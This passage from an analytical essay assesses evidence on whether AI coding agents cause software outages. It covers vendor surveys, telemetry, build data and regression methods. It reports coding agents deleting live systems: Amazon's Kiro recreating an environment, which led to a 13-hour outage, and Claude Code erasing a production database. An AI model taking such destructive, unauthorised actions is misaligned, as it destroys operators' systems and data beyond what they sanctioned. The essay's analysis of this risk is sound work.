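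A second survey produced almost the same figure. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Undo, which sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies in July and August 2026. It found that 81% said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to its use of AI coding tools in the last six months. The agreement between the surveys doesn't show how large the problem is, because a company that had one such incident is counted the same as a company that had many. If 7% of incidents are AI-linked, a company with 24 incidents in six months has an 82% chance of at least one AI-linked incident (1 − 0.93^24). A company with 100 incidents has the same chance if under 2% of them are AI-linked.

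Linking a failure to AI-written code also doesn't show that AI caused it. In New Relic's sample, 67% of leaders said AI wrote or heavily reworked between 51% and 75% of their weekly code. If AI wrote 60% of a company's changes, and those changes failed half as often as human ones, AI would still be linked to 43% of the failures.

Of the same leaders, 94% rated the code above human-written code at review. This figure and the 78% could both be accurate. If a company ships three times as many changes, each slightly safer than before, its leaders could correctly report both better code and more incidents. Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026) instead presents the contrast as a gap between perception and reality.

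According to Stokel-Walker, 93% of Undo's respondents said an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of an issue's root cause. This casts doubt on Undo's other results, because leaders may be blaming or clearing AI based on a diagnosis that AI got wrong.

New Relic sells observability, a kind of monitoring, and two of its findings may be true but are also reasons to buy monitoring. It found that 96% of respondents, all of them potential customers, rated observability as very or extremely important for AI-written code. Five months earlier, its *2026 AI Impact Report* (2026) had credited AI features in monitoring products with faster incident resolution and with letting organisations ship code about 80% more often.

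### Two Faros figures that do not fit together

Faros sells a platform that draws on its customers' code, ticket and incident systems, so it can count incidents instead of asking about them. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) covers 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams over about two years, up to March 2026. For each team, Faros calculated the percentage change in each metric between the two quarters with the lowest AI adoption and the two with the highest. Incidents per pull request rose 242.7%, and monthly incidents rose 57.9%.

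Adoption was rising across the industry in those years, so the quarters with low adoption are probably mostly early and those with high adoption mostly late. If so, the comparison mixes the effects of AI with those of everything else that changed, such as growth in customers or a new tool that opens incidents automatically. Faros also reported a metric only if it had data from at least six companies and a statistically significant correlation with AI use. That rule excludes results that showed no change and tends to exaggerate the rest. Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests, although they reviewed 25% of them and many developers ran their tools in agent mode. The figures therefore describe people working with AI and provide little evidence about agents working alone.

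The two incident figures also conflict. Incidents per pull request is monthly incidents divided by monthly pull requests, so the number of pull requests must have fallen by 54% (1.579 / 3.427 = 0.46). But Faros found that merged pull requests per developer rose 16.2%. Both can be true of the same teams only if the number of developers fell by 60%. If the number of developers had stayed the same, the reported rises in incidents and merged pull requests per developer would have raised incidents per pull request by 36%, not 243%.

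The bug figures pass the same test. Bugs per developer rose 54% and bugs per pull request rose 28.7%, which together imply 20% more pull requests per developer, close to the reported 16.2%. The problem seems limited to the incident data.

A halving of pull requests is therefore very unlikely, which leaves the samples or the averaging. Each metric can rest on a different set of companies, and the ones that supplied incidents per pull request may not be the ones that supplied monthly incidents. Averaging could produce the mismatch even within one sample, because a team whose pull requests nearly stopped has an enormous percentage change in the ratio. In this invented example, five teams start with the same number of pull requests and the same number of incidents:

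| Team | Pull requests | Monthly incidents | Incidents per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of four teams | +43% | +70% | +19% |
| Fifth team | −91% | +10% | +1,122% |
| Average of the five changes | +16% | +58% | +240% |

The averages nearly reproduce the published figures, although pooling the five teams would give a rise of only 36%. Faros excluded outliers, so a team this extreme is less likely, and it is more likely that the metrics came from different samples. Faros doesn't publish the sample or averaging method behind each metric, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. The 57.9% figure is safer to quote because it doesn't depend on a second quantity.

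Faros then treated the ratio as a probability, saying the chance of an incident for every merged pull request had "more than tripled". It repeats this in a heading of its *Frequently Asked Questions* but corrects it in the text below, calling the figure "a ratio, not a probability" because one pull request can be linked to several incidents.

Newer figures from Faros, covering its latest 12 months of data, show incidents per pull request up only 14.5% and monthly incidents up 125.4%. These two figures do agree if pull requests roughly doubled (2.254 / 1.145 = 1.97). Faros concludes that the quality of each change has "stabilized significantly". That may be true, but in the earlier dataset 80% of teams already had more than half their developers using AI every week. The 12-month window therefore probably compares heavy use with heavier use, and a smaller rise from a later starting point doesn't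 show that quality has recovered. The first ratio may also have been wrong.

The average time to fix an incident rose 25.8%. If that figure and the 125.4% come from the same teams, the total time spent on incidents nearly tripled during the months when the ratio seemed to improve.

The growth in pull requests also varies widely between the datasets. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* lists merges per developer as up 98% in the 2025 data and 16.2% in the 2026 data, and the newest pair of incident figures again implies a doubling. Differences this large suggest that the mix of companies matters a great deal.

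Faros presents its telemetry as a correction to DORA's survey, arguing that surveys capture how developers feel. It disputes DORA's view that strong engineering practice protects a team from AI's downsides, because it found the same deterioration in mature organisations. Telemetry has a real advantage over surveys for counting merges, but a smaller one for counting incidents, which enter the data only when a person or a tool opens a record.

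Other writers have misreported the figures further. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani writes that the defect rate per developer went "from 9% to 54%". Those numbers are growth rates from two separate datasets, which Faros warns against treating as one panel. In *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2026), a graphic headed with Faros' 22,000 developers shows incidents up 23.5%, a number that isn't in the text of Faros' report. It also shows merge times falling by 20%, whereas Faros found that the average time in review had tripled.

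These choices matter when a company uses one of the figures in a budget. DORA's May 2026 publication covers AI's return on investment, and any calculation of that return has to subtract the cost of added failures. Take a company that has ten incidents a month at $20,000 each and saves $150,000 a month in engineers' time by using AI. A 57.9% rise in incidents would cost about $116,000 a month, which is less than the company saves. A 125.4% rise would cost about $251,000 and exceed the savings. If growth in customers caused the whole increase, AI added no incident costs.

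### Broken builds at CircleCI

CircleCI sells continuous integration, a service that builds code and runs its tests when developers push it. CircleCI calls each run a workflow and reports how many workflows succeed on the main branch, the shared copy of the code from which teams usually release.

In February 2026, CircleCI (2026) put that success rate at 70.8%, the lowest in over five years. The typical team needed 72 minutes to repair a broken main branch, 13% longer than a year before. In the heading above these numbers, CircleCI blamed AI-generated code for breaking more often, but the numbers cover all code on main branches, including code written by people.

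The rate then rose to 76.7% in the second quarter (CircleCI, 2026), still below the mid-80s results of 2023–2024 and the recommended 90%. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), published in CircleCI's newsletter, reports that by August success on main had "recovered from a five-year low" and developers were repairing broken main branches sooner. It draws on more than 22 million workflows from that month but gives no percentage for the recovery.

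The later rebound counts against treating the February low as proof that AI breaks software, because the number of feature-branch workflows active on a typical day grew 40% between the first quarter and August. (A feature branch is a separate copy of the code where developers prepare a change.) Teams may have adapted, the models may have improved, or AI may have contributed less to the low than CircleCI thought. The averages are not split by author, so they are consistent with all three explanations.

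Part of the change in the success rate could come from how CircleCI counts failures. When a fault breaks the main branch, every later workflow can fail until somebody repairs it. Suppose 10 faults occur over 100 workflows and each makes three workflows fail, for a success rate of 70%. If developers repair each fault one workflow sooner, the rate rises to 80%, although the code is as faulty as before. In 2026 repairs got faster and the success rate rose, so faster repair may explain some of the recovery.

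A failed build isn't an incident. The tests may have stopped a fault that would otherwise have reached users, or they may have failed for no good reason. A fall in build success shows that teams are spending more time on repairs, but the number of incidents could rise or fall.

CircleCI, which sells validation, argues that AI produces more code than teams can validate. *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) found that the median team's activity rose 15% on feature branches and fell 7% on main. In the *2026 Q2 State of Software Delivery Report* (2026), CircleCI found that main-branch activity was level with the year before, which it attributed partly to the better success rate. The evidence that a minority of teams is succeeding is weaker. CircleCI found that main-branch activity grew 26% in the top 5% of teams, but Bowley, in *More code, less delivery*, noticed that this group's average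 pipeline lasts six seconds. A program can hardly be compiled and tested in that time, so the group may consist largely of trivial automated jobs.

### Amazon, December 2025 to March 2026

Unlike these averages, press reports of particular outages give plenty of detail but no denominator for calculating a rate. The most detailed example is Amazon's. Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, quotes the Financial Times on the March 2026 briefing note. Besides the reference to AI-assisted changes that someone deleted, the note described incidents with a "high blast radius" and new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". From then on, junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior colleague to approve their AI-assisted changes.

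Amazon told Fortune that this was a regular weekly operations meeting (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*). In its public reply, Amazon attributed the one incident that it said involved AI to a user error, which its systems had allowed to spread too far.

The note and the denial conflict less than they seem to, because the note concerned a trend over months, while Amazon's reply appears to concern the handful of incidents then in the news. An "AI-assisted change" may also be one that a person made with a chatbot's help, without an agent. Orosz blurs this distinction in a summary that attributes a jump in retail outages to Amazon's own AI agents, which is more than the quoted note supports.

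The 13-hour interruption of December 2025 did involve an agent. Four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system, and that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon called this user error. Orosz largely agrees, arguing that nobody blames a text editor for a bad edit and that the engineer who set no guardrails is responsible.

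To measure Kiro's effect on the outage, we would need to know what the same engineers would have done that day without it, not just who was responsible. They might have edited one setting and caused no interruption, or one of them might have run the same deletion by hand. Narrower permissions would probably have prevented the outage, and a different tool might have too. If either change would have been enough, it makes no sense to split the cause between them by percentage. Amazon also has a reason to prefer the explanation about permissions, because it sells Kiro to other companies.

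Amazon conceded that an AI tool was present, but outsiders can do little to check the rest of its account. Even if Amazon is right about the cause, the interruption belongs in a count of failures from all causes.

### From a case to a rate

A single case can show that a type of failure is possible. Nolan describes how Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, used Anthropic's agent Claude Code to update a website. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. The agent erased the live network, services and database, including years of course data, which Grigorev recovered with help from Amazon's cloud support. Grigorev blamed over-reliance on the agent, which had made and executed the changes from start to finish.

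This is enough evidence for a company to switch on a safeguard that takes little effort and could prevent a large loss, even if it doesn't know how often the accident happens. An agent with live credentials can turn a small mistake into a lost database, and Claude Code has settings that make it ask for permission first.

Whether agents make software less reliable overall depends on the failures they cause minus the failures they prevent. Nobody reports an outage that an agent prevented, for example by noticing an expiring certificate. Suppose agents cause 30 outages in a year and prevent 50. Users have 20 fewer outages, but a reader of the news could learn of at most the 30 that happened and would conclude that agents do harm.

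Near misses do become public when someone has a reason to report them. David Loker of CodeRabbit told Nolan about plausible AI-written code that would have taken down the company's database if anyone had released it. His account is a useful warning, but it also promotes code review, which CodeRabbit sells.

The number of published agent failures depends on how much people use agents, how often each use goes wrong, and how likely a failure is to reach the press. A rise in published failures therefore doesn't show that agents are becoming riskier to use. If use quadruples while the failure rate halves, the number of published failures doubles, assuming the press reports the same share of them.

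A company can use its own cases to estimate how often agents cause outages if it also knows how many times they could have caused one. If a complete log shows 2,000 agent sessions on live systems and one of them caused an outage, the estimated rate is one in 2,000, with a 95% confidence interval from about one in 80,000 to one in 360. For comparison, the company would need the same figure for engineers doing similar work without agents, and very few companies keep a log of that.

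## Comparing agent-written changes with human-written ones

Few companies log their agents' sessions, but every code repository keeps a history of its changes, which researchers use to compare agent-written changes with human-written ones. They have to work out whether an agent or a person wrote each change. Because the history rarely records incidents, they also need a proxy for failure that they can find in the code. Errors at either step can be large enough to determine the result.

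### Working out who wrote a change

| Record | What it marks | Human work it counts as an agent's | Agent work it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration file for agents, such as AGENTS.md | A repository, from the day the file appears | Everything people write there afterwards | Use before the file existed, or without one |
| Label, branch name or account on a pull request | One pull request | Pull requests that a person mostly wrote | Work submitted under a person's name with no mark |
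| Tool usage log | A person and a time | Changes the person wrote by hand that day | Tools the company doesn't log |
| Byte-level provenance | Each piece of text as it enters the editor | Generated text that a person then reworked | Code copied in from a tool outside the system |

Most of these errors make agents and people look more alike than they are. Let *a* be the share of changes labelled as agents' work that people really wrote, and *b* the share of changes labelled human that agents really wrote. If mislabelled changes fail as often as others by the same kind of author, then

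measured difference in failure rates = (1 − a − b) × true difference.

Identifying agent work from configuration files produces the largest error under this formula. If agents write 20% of the changes in a repository and a researcher counts all of them as agent work, *a* is 80% and at most a fifth of the true difference remains. That error is acceptable in a project-level study of adoption, but not in a comparison of individual changes. Usage logs limit the error to the changes one person makes in a working day, but they introduce another problem, because the heaviest users may be more experienced than their colleagues or under more pressure.

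Most open-source studies rely on labels to tell agent-written changes from human-written ones. Many use AIDev, a public dataset of about 930,000 agent pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub, which identifies agents by branch names, bot accounts and co-author lines. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports audits of both labels. Of 325 merged pull requests labelled as agents' work, 6.2% were human work and another 21.8% were mixed. Of 200 labelled human, 5.5% showed signs that an AI tool had written the code or the description. The 6.2% and 5.5% error rates alone would make a measured difference about 12% smaller than the true one. But AI help often leaves no sign, and if agents had written half of the "human" pull requests, the measured difference would be only 44% of the true one.

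The formula fails if people hide the label selectively. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) explains that Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them. A developer can polish an agent's work and submit it under an ordinary branch name. The work that keeps its label would then look worse than agent work in general.

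The human baseline can also include bots. In the audit by Rahman and colleagues, 21% of the pull requests counted as human came from older automation, such as bots that update dependencies. These bots contributed under 0.2% of the lines counted as human, so they hardly affect a study that counts lines, but they may make up a fifth of the baseline in a study that counts pull requests.

Data can also go missing unevenly. GitHub withholds file details for very large pull requests. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) found that a recent version of AIDev had lost 94.5% of Claude Code's merged pull requests from June and July 2025 for this reason, so those that remain are probably the small ones.

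Byte-level provenance avoids most of these problems because the editor records the source of text as it arrives. But it shows only who produced the text, not who had the idea. If the Amazon engineer who followed an AI tool's outdated advice typed the change by hand, that change would count as human-written.

### Google's C++ study

The largest study to use byte-level provenance comes from Google. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tracked 3.52 million changes in all languages from April 2025 to April 2026. The AI-generated share of code with known provenance rose from 29% to 69%. The study then examined C++, which is common in performance-sensitive systems, and found that the share rose from 29% to 63%.

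| Outcome in C++ | AI-generated changes relative to human-written ones |
|---|---|
| Build failures | about 1.3 times |
| Findings from sanitizers, tools that catch errors such as bad memory use as a program runs | about 1.3 times |
| Reverts, changes that undo an earlier change | about 0.9 times |
| Review threads that block submission | 1.92 times |
| Review comments | 1.39 times |
| Rounds of review | 1.24 times |
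| Time to merge | 1.19 times |

Tran and colleagues conclude that checks and reviewers catch the fatal errors, but that AI-generated code requires more maintenance and computing resources. That fits the table, although their summary also calls the build failure rate "comparable", which understates a 30% excess.

The ratios are unadjusted, and the AI-generated changes were larger. The median AI-generated change touched 89 lines, compared with 33 for the median human one. Larger changes give a build more chances to fail, so size may explain some of the excess failures. Reviewers left 1.39 times as many comments on AI-generated changes, but those changes were about 2.7 times as long, so reviewers may well have commented less per line.

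Over the year, the processor use of functions made up mostly of AI-generated code grew to 1.31 times its starting level, compared with 1.25 times for mostly human-written functions, a relative gap of about 5%. Memory use grew to nearly 1.36 and 1.25 times its starting level, respectively, a gap of about 8%. Both measures are shares of the whole application's use. The researchers compared functions with similar amounts of editing, but teams may have used AI more on functions that were taking on new work, and the resource use of those functions would have grown anyway.

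There is a plausible mechanism, though. AI-generated code contained about twice as many loops and made fewer calls to standard libraries, which specialists have optimised. It also drew 39% more warnings about copying data unnecessarily. The researchers removed the bodies of 50 functions and asked an agent to rewrite them. Without advice, the new versions drew 1.26 efficiency warnings per function, against 1.28 for the originals, so the gap between AI and existing code nearly vanished when the task was the same. When the prompt named the kinds of inefficiency to avoid, the agent's figure fell to 1.12. However, the researchers had picked functions with at least one such warning, which inflates the figure for the originals.

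Tran and colleagues write that their adjustments "do not convert the study into a causal estimate". They name task difficulty, the repository, the author's experience and local review habits as possible causes of both AI use and the outcomes. The data also mix autocompletion with agents, and models from the start of the year with much better ones from the end, so the study can't isolate the effect of agents. The researchers also didn't count incidents.

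### Reverts and defects in open source

In open source, whether agent-written changes are reverted more often than human-written ones seems to depend on the agent. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 37,623 pull requests, 33,596 of them from five agents, and followed the merged ones for 90 days. The revert rate was 11.5% for humans, 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin, while the rates for Copilot (12.5%), Cursor (11.4%) and Claude Code (10.5%) were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate.

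The comparison between Codex and people is weak because at least 45% of the Codex pull requests came from repositories with no human baseline. Kraishan took the human pull requests from 810 repositories that agents also used. Those repositories contain only 9,750 agent pull requests from all five vendors, but the Codex revert rate is based on 17,756 pull requests from Codex alone. Codex may be better than people, or people may use it in repositories where reverts are rare.

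The definition of a revert is also loose. Kraishan looked for revert-style messages among later commits to the file that the pull request changed most, apparently without checking which change each commit undid. If a busy file receives twelve more commits in 90 days, and 1% of all commits are reverts, there is an 11% chance that at least one of the twelve is a revert, even if the original pull request had no faults. This makes 11.5% a doubtful estimate of how often human changes fail. It doesn't explain Codex's low rate, though, because the files Codex changed received slightly more later commits than the files humans changed.

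Breaking changes show how much the task matters. A breaking change alters part of a program that other code may rely on, for example by renaming a function. Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, built a detector for Python and ran it on 60,324 patches, each covering the edits to one file. It flagged 3.45% of agent patches and 7.40% of human ones. By task, the results were:

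| Task | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores, such as routine upkeep | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Agents look safer overall partly because the human patches are mostly new features, where people break things most often. The overall human breakage rate is so close to the rate for features that features must make up at least 86% of the human patches. If both groups had split their patches evenly between refactoring and chores, the rates would be 8.0% for agents and 4.7% for people. The overall rates are therefore a poor guide for a team that wants agents for upkeep. The detector is fairly precise, since two reviewers confirmed 90 and 88 of 94 sampled detections, but it flags potential breaks even when no other code uses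 the altered function.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, came closest to counting defects. They compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 merged human ones from the same Python repositories and periods. They searched for later commits with words such as "fix", "bug" or "fail" in the message, then used an algorithm called SZZ to find the earlier commits that had last changed the lines each fix altered. They divided each repository's period of agent use into four quarters. In every quarter, a smaller share of agent pull requests contained a commit that SZZ identified as the source of a bug, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last quarter, and it was tiny in that quarter too.

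SZZ makes many errors. In an earlier test that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite, the version they used had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.67, so most of the commits it flagged had not introduced bugs, and it missed a third of those that had. With that accuracy, if 10% of human changes and 20% of agent changes caused bugs, SZZ would flag about 17% and 23%, making a doubling look like an increase of a third. The study is decent evidence against a very large difference in either direction, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

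Changes to both application code and deployment files deserve separate attention because deployment files control how software is built and released. Soualhi and Suleiman found that these joint changes made up about 4.5% of merged agent pull requests in each of two datasets, compared with 3.3% of human ones. In AIDev, one of the two datasets, they paired 687 joint changes with similar agent pull requests that changed only application code. The joint changes took a median of 16.6 hours to merge, compared with 3.5 hours for the others. The median difference within pairs was only 50 minutes, so a minority of very slow merges accounts for most of the gap. The 80 pairs from the other dataset showed no clear difference.

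The study is presented as causal, but matching on the agent, the language, the kind of code, the presence of tests and the number of files can't remove differences in difficulty. The study also measured delay and review, not failure. The more worrying result is that 43% of the paired joint changes in AIDev, and 56% in the other dataset, merged without any comment or review from another person, typically in about half an hour.

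### Whether agent code lasts longer

Other researchers measure how long merged code survives before someone changes or deletes it. Published findings differ on whether agent code lasts longer than human code, about as long, or not as long. Rahman and colleagues tested how much of this disagreement is explained by the methods used. They analyzed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 repositories, varying nine choices of method, such as how to track a line when it moves, whether to count lines or pull requests, and whether to compare code only within the same repository. They ran 88 analyses, 44 for Devin and 44 for the other four agents, whose work developers supervise more closely.

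For the supervised agents, agent code lasted longer than human-written code in 24 analyses, showed no difference in 19 and was altered sooner in one. Most of this came from Copilot. Devin's code lasted longer in one analysis, showed no difference in 40 and was altered sooner in three.

Devin's result is unstable because one pull request contains 41.7% of all its lines, and hardly any of those lines were altered. The hazard ratio compares how likely agent and human lines are to be altered at any given moment, and a value above 1 means that agent lines tend to be altered sooner. Across repositories, Devin's ratio was 0.90 when each line had equal weight and 1.19 when each pull request had equal weight. Both ways of counting are valid, but they can lead to opposite conclusions.

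The treatment of uncertainty mattered just as much. Developers often alter many lines of a repository in one commit, so those lines aren't independent evidence. When Rahman and colleagues treated them as independent, 15 of the 22 analyses comparing Devin with people across repositories found that Devin's code was altered sooner. When they accounted for the grouping, only 3 did. They found no difference within repositories, but only 31 repositories contained both Devin and human code. That comparison could have detected only a hazard ratio below 0.32 or above 3.13, so Devin's code could have been altered at twice the human rate without the study detecting it.

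They also re-ran five published designs on their own data. Where the outcomes were comparable, the main results generally changed depending on a single choice. Xia and Miller had reported that agent code needed more corrective maintenance, with a hazard ratio of 1.49. On the new data, using keyword rules to identify which commits were fixes gave a ratio of 0.68, while using language models gave 1.37. Neither ratio was statistically significant.

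The time taken to merge or close a pull request also depends more on the repository for agents than for people. In 280 repositories that received pull requests from both, Russo found that the variance between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents. An average pooled over many repositories therefore predicts an agent's results in a particular repository even less well than it predicts a person's.

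### How well the proxies track incidents

None of these studies checks its proxy against a record of incidents, so the link between them has to be argued.

Reverts probably come closest to measuring reliability, because undoing a change is a common response to an outage. But people also revert changes that were premature rather than faulty, and they can fix a fault with a new change instead of a revert. Agents make such fixes easier because they can write them in minutes. If people reverted 60% of faulty human changes but only 40% of faulty AI-generated ones, Google's revert ratio of 0.9 would mean that AI-generated changes were faulty 1.35 times as often.

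Researchers could find those cases by looking for hotfixes, the quick repairs that follow a faulty release, if they could tell which changes were hotfixes. They usually look for a prompt follow-up to the same code. According to Rahman and colleagues, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agent pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing a verified fix within 30 days. Fixes need verifying because agents often deliver one task in several parts, and a simple count of early follow-ups would include the later parts as repairs. Devin, for example, typically altered its own code 2.8 days after the merge, and in 14 of 20 sampled cases it was continuing the original work.

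SZZ can only trace fixes that have been identified, and keyword searches identify them poorly. The keyword rules that Rahman and colleagues tested agreed only weakly with human labels (a kappa of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), while language models reached about 0.7, as high as a second person. An earlier version of the rules mistook the "auth" in "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to their commits, for a sign of preventive work, so the line that identified agent commits also skewed how they were classified. SZZ also can't trace a fix that only adds lines, such as a missing check, because there is no old line to trace back.

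Churn, the rate at which people rework code, has some support as a predictor of defects, but it is a poor guide to failure in these comparisons. After correcting for labelling errors, Rahman and colleagues estimate that only about a quarter of the commits that altered agent or human code fixed a defect. Dividing churn by the size of the original change adds another distortion. Kraishan reports a median of 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 changed lines for Claude Code and 5.3 for people, but Claude Code's typical pull request changed 495 lines and the typical human one changed 52. This difference in size could account for nearly the whole gap, since three follow-up commits to each pull request would give rates of 0.6 and 5.8.

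Static-analysis warnings, which a tool raises by reading code without running it, are the measure least directly related to incidents. In the Google study, two categories made up 82% of the extra warnings in AI-generated code compared with human-written code. One was needless copying. The other was almost entirely untidy use of header files, which contain declarations shared between C++ files. Untidy use of headers rarely takes a service down. Warnings about correctness and safety, which matter more for reliability, were 6% less common in AI-generated code.

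Build failures and defect counts both depend on where errors are caught. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) examined the full session records of a 21,000-line tool written entirely by Claude. In 14.3% of the steps in which Claude generated code, it made an error that its own tests caught before any commit. These errors don't appear in the repository's history. Judged by build failures, an agent that tests its work privately will therefore seem more reliable than one that leaves testing to the shared system, even if both deliver the same code.

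A company can test a proxy, such as reverts, by checking whether it flagged the changes known to have triggered past incidents, separately for agent and human changes. If 30 of 50 harmful human changes and 29 of 50 harmful agent changes were reverted, reverts miss many failures but are still usable for a comparison. If only 15 of the 50 agent changes were reverted, the comparison is biased in the agents' favour.

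### What a comparison of changes leaves out

Comparing agent-written changes with human-written ones would not measure the effect of agents on a service, even with perfect labels and a complete record of failures, because the human-written changes don't show what would have happened without agents.

Comparing failure rates can mislead, partly because people choose which work to give agents. Soualhi and Suleiman found that 18–25% of merged agent pull requests touched only documentation, tests or similar files, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues list documentation, dependencies and testing as the most common tasks. Handing over easy work also leaves people with harder work. For example, suppose half of a team's changes are easy and half are hard, and people cause failures in 1% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones, or 3% overall. If agents take over the easy half and fail in 2% of it, a comparison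 shows a failure rate of 2% for agents and 5% for people. The agents look more reliable, even though they doubled the failure rate on the easy changes and raised the team's overall rate to 3.5%.

Adjusting for task type helps only as far as the categories reflect difficulty. "Bug fix" covers both correcting a misspelt label and fixing a fault that appears once a month under heavy load.

Reviewers also treat agent-written and human-written changes differently, but they aren't consistently stricter with either. At Google they blocked AI-generated changes more often. In open source, Russo found that agent pull requests were about three times as likely as human ones to be merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment. For pull requests from outside contributors, Soualhi and Suleiman found that another person reviewed 64% of the agent ones and 83% of the human ones. The failure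 rate of merged changes therefore depends on both the agent and its reviewers. In Kraishan's data, maintainers merged 43% of Copilot's pull requests, 83% of Codex's and 76% of people's. Copilot's near-human revert rate applies only to the 43% that were merged, so a company that lets agents merge their own work shouldn't expect to match it.

Extra work for reviewers can also make human changes worse. If AI-generated changes always drew 1.39 times as many comments, the growth in their share of Google's C++ changes would have raised the comments on an average change by about 11%, even with no increase in the number of changes. Reviewers with fixed hours have to take the time for those extra comments from something else. Suppose 2% of human changes failed before a team adopted agents, and hurried review later brings the failure rate of both human and agent changes to 3%. Comparing the two groups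 then shows no difference, although agents caused the whole increase. This is interference, because the agents also affect the human changes used as the baseline.

None of these studies measures that effect, and better matching of pull requests can't reveal it, because every human change on the team went through the same crowded review queue. To detect it, a study needs human changes from teams whose reviewers have no agent work to read, or from the same team before it started using agents.

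## Difference-in-differences when teams adopt at different times

Difference-in-differences combines two baselines, the same team before it had agents and other teams that still have none. Suppose a payments team had 20 incidents in the quarter before it adopted an agent and 26 in the quarter after. A search team at the same company had no agent in either quarter, and its incidents also rose.

| Team | Before | After | Change |
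|---|---|---|---|
| Payments (adopts an agent) | 20 | 26 | +6 |
| Search (no agent) | 10 | 14 | +4 |

Comparing payments with its own past would blame the agent for six extra incidents, although something also pushed up incidents at search. Comparing the two teams in the second quarter would blame it for twelve, although payments always had more. Subtracting one change from the other deals with both problems:

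effect = (26 − 20) − (14 − 10) = +2.

The calculation assumes a counterfactual in which payments, without the agent, would have gone from 20 to 24. This is the parallel trends assumption. In symbols, let Y(0) be the number of incidents a team would have without an agent. Then

E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before], for payments = E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before], for search.

The two teams can start at different levels, as long as they would have changed by the same amount without the agent. Nobody can observe how payments would have changed without its agent in the second quarter, so no test can prove this assumption. The method also assumes that teams don't react before they adopt. A team that expects its agent in July might put off risky work until then, which would make June more reliable than usual and make the agent look more harmful than it is.

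### How the usual regression goes wrong

With many teams and months, researchers have usually fitted a regression:

incidents of team i in month t = α(i) + β(t) + τ × D(i,t) + error.

α(i) is a separate intercept for each team, β(t) is a separate intercept for each month, and D is 0 until the team adopts and 1 from then on. Economists call this model two-way fixed effects. With two teams and two periods, τ equals the +2 above.

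When teams adopt agents at different times, τ can be badly wrong. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess (2021), in *Revisiting Event Study Designs*, show this with an example of two units and three periods. The table applies their example to two teams that would each have had 10 incidents per period without agents. The early team adopts in period 2 and the late team in period 3.

| Team | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
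|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Late | 10 | 10 | 11 |

The agent adds one incident to the early team in period 2 and three in period 3, and one to the late team in period 3. It does harm every time, yet the regression returns exactly 0, because it averages a good comparison with a bad one:

- From period 1 to period 2, it compares the early team with the late team, which has no agent yet: (11 − 10) − (10 − 10) = +1.
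- From period 2 to period 3, it compares the late team with the early team, which already has an agent: (11 − 10) − (13 − 11) = −1.

The early team's rise from 11 to 13 is growing harm from its agent, but the regression takes it for a trend that both teams share and subtracts it. Borusyak and colleagues call this a "forbidden comparison". In terms of the true effects, the estimate is

τ = (early, period 2) + ½ × (late, period 3) − ½ × (early, period 3) = 1 + ½ − 1½ = 0.

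If the harm to the early team had grown to five incidents in period 3, the regression would have returned −1, and the agent would have seemed to prevent incidents. A benefit that builds up slowly can disappear from the estimate in the same way. An agent's effects could easily grow over time, since a team may get better at using it while also accumulating code that nobody on the team understands.

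The minus sign comes from how the regression separates adoption from the team and month intercepts. It first predicts each team's exposure in each period as the team's average plus the period's average minus the overall average. The early team has an agent in two thirds of the periods, both teams have one in period 3, and the overall average is one half, so the early team's predicted exposure in period 3 is 2/3 + 1 − 1/2 = 7/6. Its actual exposure is only 1, so the regression gives its incidents in that period a negative weight.

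A company can check for negative weights before it looks at any incidents. If every team has data for every month, the company first counts the team-months from never-adopting teams before any team adopts. It then counts the team-months after adoption begins in which later adopters are still waiting. Borusyak and colleagues prove that no weight is negative if the first count is at least as large as the second. Suppose ten teams never adopt, and thirty adopt at a rate of five a month from July to December. With data from January, the counts are 60 and 75, and some weights are negative. Adding data from the previous November and December raises the first count to 80 and removes the negative weights, although the weights may still be very unequal.

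In *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, Hull (2026) re-estimated 1,430 specifications from 116 economics papers. Switching to a newer estimator changed the sign of the result in 12.0% or 14.9% of comparisons, depending on the estimator. The sign changed and the two estimates differed by a statistically significant amount in only 2.8% or 3.9% of comparisons. Some of these reversals may also come from failures of parallel trends, which Hull's analysis doesn't separate out.

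Studies of companies seem to fare worse. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, applied the same procedure to 355 specifications from 40 papers in two business journals and found sign changes in 18.0% and 25.1% of comparisons. For one of the two newer estimators, the clearest predictor of a sign change was the absence of units that never adopted. This is a concern for studies of agents, because many companies plan to give every team an agent.

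### Three ways to avoid the bad comparison

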